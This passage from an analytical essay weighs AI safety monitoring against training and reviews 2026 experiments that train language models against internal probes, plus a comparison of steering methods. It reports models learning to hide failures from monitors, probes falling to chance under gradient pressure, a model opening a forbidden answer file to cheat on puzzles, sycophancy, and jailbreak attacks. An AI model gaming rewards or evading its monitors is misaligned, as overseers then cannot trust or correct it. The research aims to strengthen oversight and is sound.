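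A fall in price can be treated in much the same way. Suppose that a developer spends 80% of its safety budget on training and 20% on monitoring, and that monitoring becomes four times cheaper. If the elasticity is constant, the use of monitoring relative to training rises by a factor of $4^{\sigma}$. Because each unit now costs a quarter as much, the ratio of spending becomes

$$\frac{\text{monitoring}}{\text{training}} = \frac{20}{80} \times 4^{\sigma - 1}$$

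| Elasticity | Monitoring relative to training | Monitoring's share of spending | Amount of monitoring, fixed budget | Amount of training, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as high | 11% | 2.2 times as much | 1.1 times as much |
| 1 | 4 times as high | 20% | 4 times as much | Unchanged |
| 2 | 16 times as high | 50% | 10 times as much | 0.63 times as much |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the developer more than doubles its monitoring, yet monitoring's share of the budget falls from 20% to about 11%. A forecaster who looked only at the share would think the developer was monitoring less. The forecaster could also make the opposite mistake. If monitoring became four times as expensive at the same elasticity, its share would rise to 33%, but the developer would buy less than half as much of it.

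Hicks saw a similar pattern in British data. The share of home-produced income that went to owners of property fell from about 34% in 1880 to about 31% in 1913, and he thought capital had probably grown faster than labour over that period. He inferred that the elasticity was somewhat below 1, but warned that applying the theory to history involved a lot of guesswork.

The elasticity can't be calculated from a single year's accounts, because it describes how spending responds when prices change. It also doesn't determine whether layers are substitutes in harm prevented. Hicks shows that two inputs can't have a negative cross-partial derivative if doubling both always doubles output. The spending model makes that assumption, so its inputs are complements in Edgeworth's sense even when the elasticity is 2 and cheaper monitoring takes money away from training. The 10% example doesn't satisfy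 the assumption, because only 10 points of harm can be prevented however much the developer spends.

### Costs and cases missing from the example

The example ignores false alarms, which matter because a monitor could catch every failure by blocking every request. Suppose that a million requests include 10,000 risky ones and that the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the harmless remainder, or 9,900 requests. With an untrained model it catches 900 failures, so there are 11 false alarms for each real catch. With a trained model it catches 90, so there are 110. Better training thus makes each alarm less likely to be real, which strengthens the case for calling the layers substitutes.

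It also leaves out text monitors. If a text monitor catches 90% of the failures that survive training, training and the text monitor together already meet the 0.2% limit. A probe that independently caught 90% of the rest would reduce failures from 0.1% to 0.01%, or by 0.09 percentage points. The actual performance of probes and text monitors has to be measured, but the probe's value depends heavily on which other detectors the developer already uses.

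Counting all failures equally is another simplification. The remaining 0.1% could be rude answers or help with a biological weapon, and a developer would care far more about the second. Attackers also adapt. Once they learn which requests get past the monitor, they send more of them, and the catch rate falls below the one measured before release.

### When detected failures become training data

The layers in the example never influence each other, but a developer can train the next version of the model on the failures that a monitor finds. This can make detection and training true complements. A tool that reports failures but doesn't block them prevents no harm without further training. If training on its reports halves the remaining failures, from 1% to 0.5%, the tool adds 0.5 percentage points of safety.

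For a monitor that also blocks, the result depends on whether training on its catches fixes the failures it misses. Of the 100 failures that survive training in 10,000 risky requests, the independent monitor would catch 90 and miss 10. Further training might have any of these effects:

| Effect of further training | Failures before the monitor acts | Failures the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 100 | 10 |
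| It halves both kinds of failure | 50 | 5 |
| It removes only failures the monitor can detect | 50 | 10 |
| It removes 50 detectable failures and hides 20 others | 50 | 30 |

If the training halves both kinds, the monitor, including its use as a source of training data, reduces a trained model's failures twentyfold, compared with tenfold for an untrained model. The two layers are therefore complements if the developer cares about the factor by which failures fall. They are still substitutes when measured in points of harm, because the monitor removes 0.95 points with training and 9 without it.

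If the training removes only detectable failures, users gain nothing, because the monitor would have blocked those failures anyway. The monitor's catch rate falls from 90% to 80%, although the monitor hasn't changed. In the last row, the model has learned to hide some failures from the monitor, and 0.3% of risky requests end in harm, above the limit. In all three cases with further training, the model has 50 failures before the monitor acts. A developer who checked only that number couldn't tell whether the training had made the deployed system safer or more dangerous.

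## Experiments that use internals as a training signal

The four outcomes of further training in that example were hypothetical. In 2026, several research groups ran versions of the experiment, using a probe as the detector and its score as part of the training signal. Most of the models behaved better afterwards, which contradicts the premise that internals-based tools can only report on a model. It is less clear whether the probes remained useful as detectors.

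### Training against a harmfulness probe

The most direct test is *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, which researchers in Zurich and Tübingen published in September 2026. They used probes as the only alignment signal and chose models that comply with harmful requests, so that any gain in safety had to come from the probes. The two models were Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in moderation, and Llama 3 8B Instruct after abliteration, a procedure that removes a model's tendency to refuse.

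The researchers fitted the first probe on 750 harmful and 750 benign answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset. Training then ran for up to 50 steps. At each step the model wrote answers to eight harmful and eight benign prompts, and the probe gave every token a score $z$, with positive scores meaning "harmful". The training algorithm then adjusted a small set of added weights to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\; 1 + z(h_t)\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\mathrm{base}}\,\|\,p_\theta\big)$$

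where $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$ and $n$ is the number of tokens. The first part is called a hinge loss. A token that scores 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum, one that scores −0.4 adds 0.6, and one that scores −1 or lower adds nothing, so the pressure stops once the probe rates a token as safe by a clear margin. The KL term does a similar job to the penalty in RLHF, but the researchers computed it only on ordinary instructions with harmless answers. It keeps the model close to its original self on everyday requests and leaves it freer to change on harmful ones.

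They compared a frozen probe, which stayed as they had first fitted it, with a continuously updated one. To update the probe, they ran the same labelled answers through the changed model after every step and adjusted the probe to the new activations. They also tried replacing the single linear probe with a set of 16 non-linear ones that flags a token if any member does.

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models kept complying with harmful requests. So training can change the activations a fixed detector reads without changing the behaviour it was meant to detect. Harmful compliance fell sharply when the probes were updated.

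A language model scored the answers on StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1 with higher scores for more usable harmful content. The researchers picked the step in each run with the lowest harmfulness among those that kept at least 95% of the model's original capability, and tested it on 40 held-out prompts. They gave the model each prompt directly and under two attacks, one that adds an optimised string of tokens to the prompt and one that starts the model's answer with a compliant line. The last column averages accuracy on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

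| Model and training | Direct request | Added string | Compliant opening | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral, before training** | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| DPO, 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| DPO, 5,000 pairs | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Frozen probe | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Updated probe | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| 16 updated probes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
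| **Llama, refusals removed** | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Original Llama, refusals intact | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| DPO, 750 pairs | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| DPO, 5,000 pairs | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Frozen probe | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Updated probe | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| 16 updated probes | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

Small differences in this table mean little. The Llama model with one updated probe scored 0.22 the first time and 0.35 when the researchers scored it again on the same 40 prompts. The added-string column is also hard to interpret for models that already comply, because the attack can make their answers less harmful. It lowered the abliterated Llama's score from 0.76 to 0.34. DPO's 0.03 in that column is therefore weak evidence of safety, since the same model scored 0.52 without the added string.

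The comparison with DPO matters most for the question about 2028, because here the two families of methods are alternatives for the same task. In a separate test on Mistral, the researchers trained every method on the same labelled pairs of harmful and benign answers, at four sizes from 500 to 5,000 pairs. Probe training gave a better trade-off between safety and capability at the smaller sizes, and DPO roughly caught up at 5,000. However, probe training also had the model write fresh answers at every step, while DPO learned from stored answers. This gave probe training an advantage that matching the number of pairs doesn't account for.

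DPO did badly on the abliterated Llama, and more data didn't help. This may be due more to the particular dataset and set-up than to preference optimisation itself. The original Llama, with its developer's own safety training, scored 0.09 on direct requests, better than the single updated probe and a little worse than the 16 probes, but the compliant opening raised its score to 0.59. The experiment used a few thousand preference pairs, a small fraction of what a developer uses. It therefore shows that probes can beat DPO at that scale, but not how they would compare with a full post-training programme.

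### What the trained models wrote

A low harmfulness score can come from a refusal, a safe and helpful reply, or gibberish. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the answers from the selected models with updated probes. One of these models responded to a request for a bomb-making tutorial by defining a "bomb" in cooking as an exceptionally tasty dish and giving a recipe for chicken fajitas. Another responded to a request for a strategy for posting fake customer reviews by introducing the strategy and then counting upwards past 60.

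The researchers sorted such answers into categories. Some steered towards a benign version of the request, like the fajitas. Some looked like compliance but contained placeholders or invented code that did nothing. Many, especially from Mistral, were broken text. Some of the near-zero scores in the table therefore reflect incoherent output on dangerous subjects.

The cause is the objective, which penalises activations that look harmful but doesn't specify what a good answer would be. A preference pair includes a preferred answer, which gives the model an example to move towards. A probe for harm can score a polite refusal and an irrelevant cooking recipe equally well, and the KL term applies to harmless requests, so it doesn't show the model how to handle harmful ones. The damage seems small on ordinary requests. The trained models refused at most 6% of 250 safe prompts that superficially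 resemble dangerous ones, although counting refusals could miss useless answers to harmless questions.

Honesty training had fewer side effects. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before it answers, against probes for dishonesty at 16 layers. They scored honesty by how often its answers under pressure agreed with what it said when asked plainly. The score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with single linear probes, 0.70 with sets of non-linear probes and 0.75 with sets of linear probes. The model lost no capability and its answers stayed coherent. Before training, it wrote an article with invented whistleblowers claiming that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, but afterwards it objected that the premise was false. With only 100 test prompts, each score has a standard error of about 0.05, so the overall improvement is fairly convincing but the ranking of the probes is uncertain.

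Abliteration raised the original Llama's harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed that of the models with updated probes by at most 0.07. Their safety may not survive further training, however. Training on 400 benign conversations raised the harmfulness of the Llama model with 16 updated probes from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama's went from 0.11 to 0.12. Probe training may have made only a small change to the weights, which later training overrode, but the researchers didn't test this explanation. A developer who used this method would at least have to apply it late in training, or repeat it after further training.

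### Probe scores as rewards

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model states as fact. They all work at Goodfire, an interpretability company that markets a platform called Silico for what it calls intentional design, the use of interpretability tools to guide training. Goodfire therefore has a commercial interest in showing that such training works and doesn't spoil monitoring.

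Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, the essay that sets out the idea, gives the example of a text in which someone solves mathematics problems while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at mathematics and also starts to talk like a pirate. Thomas McGrath, the company's chief scientist, wants tools that show what a model would learn from a piece of data, so that a developer can keep the mathematics and discard the pirate speech. He concedes that deleting the direction for pirate speech from each update fails. He instead proposes to avoid "fighting" the training algorithm by choosing methods that make it easier to learn the intended lesson than to work around the tool.

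The hallucination work, called RLFR (reinforcement learning from feature rewards), is the company's first demonstration. Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, wrote long answers to factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model with access to web search, picked out the checkable claims and judged whether each was true. The researchers used these labels to train one probe that locates claims in Gemma's activations and another that estimates how likely each claim is to be false.

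When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma receives a separate prompt that asks it to maintain, retract or correct what it wrote. Two more probes then grade the result, one for retractions and one for corrections. The reward is a product:

$$R = \text{legibility} \times \text{relevance} \times \text{probe score}$$

The original Gemma generates the first two numbers from the text. Because the three numbers are multiplied together, a correction that scores well on the probe but makes no sense still gets almost no reward. This partly fixes the fault that produced the fajitas, using an ordinary judgement of the model's output.

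Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations. Suppose that the original model would produce 100. The full system removes 58 of them, in three ways:

- 35 disappear because corrections remain in the text as the model continues, which makes its later claims more accurate;
- 13 disappear because a correction or retraction resolves a particular claim;
- 10 disappear because the trained model makes fewer false claims in the first place.

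Only the 10 would remain if a developer switched the probes off after training. The headline figure also depends on generating 32 attempts at each correction and using the probes to choose among them. Goodfire's post on the same work, *Features as Rewards*, adds that Gemma without this training, given the same monitoring and inserted corrections, already achieves about 25 points of the effect on later claims. Much of the gain therefore comes from detection while the model is running. The system uses probes for both jobs that the complementarity objection assigns to different methods.

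Side effects were modest, with a largest drop of 2 points across ten standard benchmarks, on a test of general knowledge. The trained model made almost as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it didn't avoid errors by saying less. Prasad and colleagues put the cost of scoring the first 300 training steps at about \$3,800 with probes and at least \$344,000 with Gemini and web search. If that ratio holds elsewhere, developers could favour probes on price alone for behaviour that is expensive to check. But Gemini both labelled the data for the probes and graded the final results, so the probes may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes, which the evaluation would miss. The researchers audited a sample by hand to limit this risk.

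After training, Goodfire ran the same reward probes on the trained model's activations. Using them to choose among attempts worked about as well as it had with the original model's activations, though Goodfire checked this on a single training run. The separate probes for detecting false claims also still worked. Of the claims they flagged, 85% were false, and they caught 56% of the hallucinations. Goodfire presents this as early evidence that training with interpretability tools need not make them useless for monitoring.

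The design makes that result less surprising. During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new model's text, not the activations of the model being trained. Anything in the new model's activations that never affected its text was therefore invisible to the probes. A frozen copy with a probe on top is close to the reward model in RLHF, so RLFR may be best described as a way to build one that takes little compute. On that description, it is a variety of preference optimisation that uses a tool from interpretability, and it protects the monitor by forgoing training on what the learning model is computing.

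### Combining a probe with another training signal

A second group at Goodfire examined that trade-off more closely. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, point out that a penalty $c(z)$ on a probe score can affect training by two routes. If $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the gradient (the direction in which training moves the weights) is

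$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[c(z)] = \mathbb{E}\big[c(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, c(z)\big]$$

The first term makes answers with a high penalty less likely. The second changes the model's activations on an answer it has already written, which lowers the penalty on that answer. Methods that treat the score as a reward use only the first term, and the hinge loss in the September experiment uses the second.

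In one of their experiments, Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers to reach a target, which was stored in a file it was told not to open. It could solve the puzzle honestly by working out that the target was always the lowest number in a range stated in the prompt. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. When the researchers subtracted a probe's score from the reward, cheating almost vanished and honest solutions reached 96 to 98%. The effect carried over to chess puzzles that the models had not been trained on, which also came with a forbidden solution file. The original model opened that file in 30% of games, and the probe-trained models opened it in at most 0.4%.

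In another experiment they added an internal penalty to DPO itself. Preference training on the open OLMo 3 models had made them more sycophantic: when a user wrongly insisted that a correct answer was mistaken, they gave way more often. Fewer than 1% of the training pairs looked sycophantic to a language model that read them, and removing suspicious pairs barely helped. Fel and colleagues instead minimised

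$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big((\nabla s \cdot v)\,(z \cdot v)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the margin between the preferred and the rejected answer, $z$ the activation, $v$ a direction that represents sycophancy, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The factor $\nabla s \cdot v$ measures how much the margin would change if the activation moved slightly along $v$, and $z \cdot v$ measures how much of $v$ is present. The penalty therefore grows when the model uses sycophancy to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. Sycophancy stayed near its pre-DPO level, while the models kept the benefits of the preference data. The method worked on models of three sizes, from 7 to 32 billion parameters.

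This last experiment fits neither option in the forecasting question. The preference data taught the model what to do, and the internal penalty removed one unwanted lesson. The number puzzle had the same division of roles, with the task reward in place of the preference data. In both cases the probe made the other training signal more valuable, so the two methods look like complements in the economic sense, even though both shape the model. The September experiment, which used a probe without such a training signal, produced the strangest answers.

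### The dispute over the held-out check

Critics of such training want a detector that stays independent of it. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda replied that all training optimises a proxy. He also said that how much training damages a particular detector is an empirical question, and he expected the answer to depend on the model's alternatives. If the model can do a task well only in the unwanted way, training will push it hard to evade the detector. If it has a good alternative, evading the detector only has to be harder than adopting that alternative.

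A critic in the comments agreed that the question was empirical but distrusted the people who would act on the evidence. In his view, developers will adopt a useful technique unless somebody has already shown that it damages monitoring, and he called this burden of proof "completely unreasonable and inverted". Nanda answered that such damage would be easy to demonstrate, and that he would probably give the project to a student. He added that critics would also have to show that the broken tool had been important. At the time, he thought probes for misuse were the only use of internals that had proved important.

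As a compromise, McGrath suggested that developers could train with one set of interpretability tools and test with another. Training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly, but tools for a single audit before release could be slow and thorough. He called all such proposals hypothetical and said their main weakness was that many interpretability tools rest on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts, so training against one could weaken the others too.

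Nanda's post listed things he didn't know, among them whether training against a frozen probe would stop him from fitting a new one later, and how much harder a probe is to break when no gradient passes through it. There are now partial answers to both. Fel and colleagues took probes fitted before training and tested them unchanged on the trained models. In the table, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. (The harmfulness rows give the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful text above a random harmless one, known as AUROC, and the puzzle rows give balanced accuracy.)

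| Behaviour and model | Gradient through the probe? | Original probe before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, Mistral | Yes | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Harmfulness, Llama | Yes | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Harmfulness, Mistral | No, reward from a frozen copy | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Harmfulness, Llama | No, reward from a frozen copy | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Forbidden file, Qwen | Yes | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Forbidden file, Qwen | No | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 |

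The rows with a gradient support the critics, because a developer who trained this way and kept using the old probe would have a monitor little better than chance on two of the three models. The probe degraded much less in the other rows, but those methods had a drawback. In the harmfulness runs, the frozen-copy reward cut harmful compliance further than the September method did, but Mistral then answered only 67% of a set of safe prompts that the researchers had not used to choose the model, down from 91%. Each harmfulness setting was run only once.

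A new probe recovered most of what the old one had lost. In the number puzzle, probes refitted to the trained model reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every variant. These results are evidence against one commenter's guess, on Nanda's post, that using the score as a reward would be worse than a direct gradient because the damage would spread to other probes.

### The disagreement about refitting

Nanda worried most about techniques that refit the probe regularly during training. He expected them to be more effective but to produce models that are hard to probe at all. He thought a developer who used a frozen probe could probably still fit a new one after training.

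*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* supports two of these three guesses. Refitting did make the technique effective, and after training against a frozen probe, a new linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama, as good as on the original models. The results so far don't support the third guess. After training with continuously updated probes, new linear probes scored 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 originally, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99 originally. The researchers take this as evidence against the view that nobody should ever train on interpretability signals. The one sign of the effect Nanda feared was that harmfulness became harder to read in some of the later layers when they fitted a new probe from scratch at every step.

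A commenter had distinguished three possible outcomes. The model might improve without changing how it represents the concept, it might change the representation in a way that a new probe can still read, or it might change it so that no new probe works. The commenter asked why, having seen the second outcome, anyone should expect the third. Nanda replied that each refit adds pressure against "the property of being probeable", and that this property will eventually break if training continues. His claim is about the long run, and the September experiment was short. It ran for 50 steps of 16 prompts, which makes 800 answers of at most 256 tokens each. InstructGPT, a small project by current standards, used 31,000 prompts in its reinforcement learning stage. Goodfire says that its hallucination probes held up over billions of tokens, but they read a frozen copy of the model, and the company's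 description of that training doesn't include any refitting. Neither experiment combined repeated refitting with heavy optimisation, the case that worried Nanda.

The size of the models also limits the evidence. The harmfulness and honesty experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and a much larger model may have more ways to represent the same thing. The tasks were also easy by Nanda's criterion. In the number puzzle, the model could earn full marks without cheating. A harder test would use problems where the model can score well only by cheating.

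The choice of concept may matter even more. A model needs to recognise harmful text to understand language, and the September researchers used ordinary conversation to keep their models close to the originals, so it would be odd if this knowledge had disappeared. In their main test, they ran stored answers from the dataset through the trained model and checked whether a new probe could tell harmful from benign. The result shows that the model still represents harm in text it reads, but it is weaker evidence that a probe would reveal the model's own intention to deceive. Fitting the new probe also required labelled examples. Developers have plenty of harmful and harmless answers, but to fit a probe for deception in a model that hides its aims, they would first have to know which of its answers were deceptive.

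The held-out check seems easier to keep for ordinary misuse than critics feared, as long as the developer replaces the old probe with one fitted after training. The experiments leave the dispute over hidden intentions, the main reason for wanting an independent check, about as unsettled as it was in February.

### What developers keep out of training

The objection holds only if developers keep internals out of training. Nanda described the convention in February 2026: training on behaviour is fine, training on the chain of thought is bad, and "no one can be bothered with the internals".

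According to the critic who objected to the burden of proof, companies have not always followed the convention on the chain of thought. He wrote that Anthropic originally optimised against it. He also wrote that OpenAI published a paper arguing that this leads models to obscure their reasoning, but still trains on the chain of thought through deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about written safety rules. He complained that OpenAI had not shown that this method avoids the problem. This is an opponent's account, not a statement of policy by either company. Amodei's warning about training on interpretability findings was a recommendation in an essay, not a commitment.

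Nanda thought the argument had been easier to win for the chain of thought, because anyone can read it and its usefulness is obvious. When he wrote, probes had less of a track record. By August, the first stage of OpenAI's monitoring used classifiers that read activations, so a developer in its position would now put that stage at risk by training against them.

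## Experiments that steer a model or inspect its preference data

Developers can also use a model's internals to change its behaviour without training on a probe's score. Researchers have steered models as they run, altered activations only during training, and used a model's features to predict what it will learn from a preference dataset.

### Good detectors that steer badly

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning. It used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that expressed it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary answers for contrast.

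Each method had to detect the concept in new text, steer the model towards it, or both. In the steering test, the model had to follow everyday instructions while working the concept into its answers. A language model then gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for the presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero, while scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5.

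| Method | How it works | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A language model writes the instruction, or judges the text | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | Learns small edits to activations | 0.741 | Not tested |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains all the weights (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | Not tested |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of added weights | 0.615 | Not tested |
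| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Uses the feature labelled with the concept | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, labelled data | Uses the feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | Uses the probe's weights as a direction | 0.098 | 0.940 |
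| Trained steering vector | Learns a vector that makes the example answers likely | 0.026 | 0.912 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept and among the worst for steering the model. Choosing an autoencoder feature by how well it detected the concept greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering.

For example, suppose that one neuron's activation is the concept plus the length of the text, and a second neuron's activation is the length alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, using weights of 1 and −1, and recovers the concept exactly. But adding those weights to the activations also lowers the second neuron's activation, so later layers receive a false length. To add only the concept, a researcher would have to raise the first activation and leave the second unchanged.

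AxBench provides less evidence about preference optimisation than its ranking might suggest, because its fine-tuning baselines were trained to imitate example answers and used no preference pairs. The best of them, LoReFT, edits activations and leaves the original weights frozen, so it could also count as an internals-based tool. Prompting works so well partly because post-training has already taught the model to follow instructions, so its lead is indirectly a success for post-training.

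In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen partly rebutted the result for sparse autoencoders in *Steering LLMs?*. They suspected that the features' automatic labels were at fault, so they relabelled features by matching them to the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, they labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active in posts with that tag and rarely elsewhere. They steered with the directions an autoencoder uses to rebuild activations rather than the weights it uses to detect features, because those weights may reflect more than the concept.

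With the 50 best matches from each forum, steering scored close to AxBench's result for LoRA but below prompting. Dropping the step that selected features for their effect on the output made little difference. So features chosen mainly because they detected a topic well could also steer towards it, which AxBench had not found. However, the comparison with LoRA favours the autoencoders, because the LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts and the Stack Exchange tags were simpler, as the rise in prompting's score on them suggests. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in production than in research.

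### Steering vectors trained on preference pairs

The trained vector at the bottom of the AxBench table learned only from examples to imitate. Researchers can instead train a vector on preferences. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a method for this called BiPO, which uses the DPO loss with one change: the weights stay frozen, and training adjusts a vector $v$ that is added to the activations $h$. If $y_T$ is an answer that shows the target behaviour and $y_O$ one that shows the opposite, the loss is

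$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(d\beta\,[\log \rho_d(y_T) - \log \rho_d(y_O)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_d(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x,\; h + d\,v)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

Here $d$ is randomly set to 1 or −1. When it is 1, the formula is the same as DPO's. When it is −1, training subtracts the vector and treats the opposite answer as preferred. Training on both cases produces a single vector that can turn the behaviour up or down.

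Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, suspected that the comparison with the original model in the denominator limited BiPO's performance. The original model is extremely unlikely to mention the Golden Gate Bridge when answering a programming question, so a loss that keeps the steered model close to the original makes it harder to steer towards such answers. Their method, RePS, drops the comparison and gives extra weight to wanted answers that are improbable under the original model. On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, it beat BiPO and the steering methods trained by imitation. It substantially narrowed the gap with prompting but did not close it.

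More importantly for safety, RePS-trained interventions used to keep a concept out of the answers withstood jailbreak prompts that defeated a written instruction. A prompt telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions can override a written instruction, but it cannot switch off a change to the activations.

Later work has made such vectors easier to use. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) train the vector's strength and direction together, so developers do not have to test many strengths for every new vector. They also apply the vector to only a few tokens of the prompt. This still affects the answer, because the model uses its stored representation of the prompt as it writes, but it does not directly change the activations of the new tokens. They report better results on AxBench than with vectors applied to every token, and a better balance between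 general ability and resistance to attacks.

*Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* (2026) used preference-trained vectors to imitate the styles of individual tutors. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used them to increase or decrease how much Llama 3.1 models seek a relationship with the user. The model was stable only at strengths between about −2 and 2, out of a tested range of −20 to 20.

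These methods belong to both families, as does preference optimisation that steers sparse features. RePS can train a steering vector, a set of LoReFT edits or LoRA weights with the same kind of loss on the same pairs. A forecaster who had to classify the three would do so by where the learned parameters are stored.

*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) makes the connection mathematically. If $L$ is a preference loss, $r$ an activation and $\eta$ the learning rate, one step of training changes the activation by

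$$r \;\rightarrow\; r - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial r}$$

This has the form of steering, with the gradient as the direction and the learning rate as the strength. The equivalence is loose, because real training changes the weights and affects the activations only through them. Thousands of training steps also produce a much more complex change than adding one fixed vector. The comparison still suggests that steering and preference training change a model in related ways, and differ mainly in how flexible and permanent the change is.

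### Probes that found hallucinations but could not correct them

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, used the same direction to test both detection and steering. They asked seven small models 500 trivia questions and fitted probes to distinguish wrong answers, which they counted as hallucinations, from right ones. The probes used activations from just before the answer began and from each of its first four tokens. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the tokens it wrote. The table gives the AUROC for each method.

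| Model | Parameters | Questions answered correctly | Probe | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 13% | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 10% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 21% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 33% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 29% | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 44% | 0.660 | 0.761 |
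| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 64% | 0.671 | 0.752 |

The probes worked moderately well at best, and confidence outperformed them in the five larger models. Their remaining advantage is that they can raise a warning before the model has written anything, while measuring confidence requires at least part of an answer. In three of the models, the early signal looked stronger than the later one, but after correction for multiple tests the difference was statistically significant only in Pythia-1.4B.

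Roy and colleagues then tried to correct the wrong answers. They took the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers and added it just before the answer began, at three strengths in each direction. Steering corrected none of the wrong answers in any of the seven models, at any strength.

The neuron example doesn't explain this failure well, because the researchers steered with a difference in means, not the probe's raw weights. But a direction can also predict a failure without being part of its cause. Yellowed fingers predict lung cancer, but cleaning them doesn't prevent it. Suppose a model's activations contain a quantity $c$ that later layers use to compute the answer, and an exact copy $e$ that they don't use. A probe that reads $e$ is as accurate as one that reads $c$. Adding 3 to $e$ completely changes that probe's output but doesn't change the model's answer.

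Trivia questions add a simpler obstacle, which is that the model may never have learned the answer. If it never learned who won a particular cup final, shifting its activations along an axis between "likely right" and "likely wrong" can't supply the name. The shift might make the model admit that it doesn't know, which would be an improvement, but the test counted only factually correct answers as corrections.

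It is also hard to generalise from the result because the researchers intervened at only one token position, and they accept that a broader intervention might succeed. A rate of exactly zero is a little suspicious too. They report it even when the models chose words with some randomness, which should occasionally turn a wrong answer into a right one by chance. The intervention or the scoring may be faulty, so the experiment needs independent replication.

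Steering works for some other properties. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), researchers offered a model pairs of tasks, added a "preference vector" to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. This controlled which task the model chose, even when one was harmful and the other benign, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. Steering worked best at an earlier layer than the one where probes generalised best, so the best layer for reading a property is not always the best one for changing it.

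### Altering activations only during fine-tuning

Two methods from 2025 intervene on activations only during fine-tuning, to control what the weights learn, and leave the finished model to run normally.

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), by Casademunt and colleagues, removes an unwanted concept from the activations while the model trains. If $v$ is a direction of length one that represents the concept, the intervention is

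$$h \;\rightarrow\; h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

The model can't use the concept to fit the training data, so it has to fit them another way. Preventative steering, by Chen and colleagues, does the reverse. They compute a persona vector, the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a character trait and when it doesn't, then add that vector while training on data that would encourage the trait. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training needs to change the weights less to produce it. The developer removes the vector after training.

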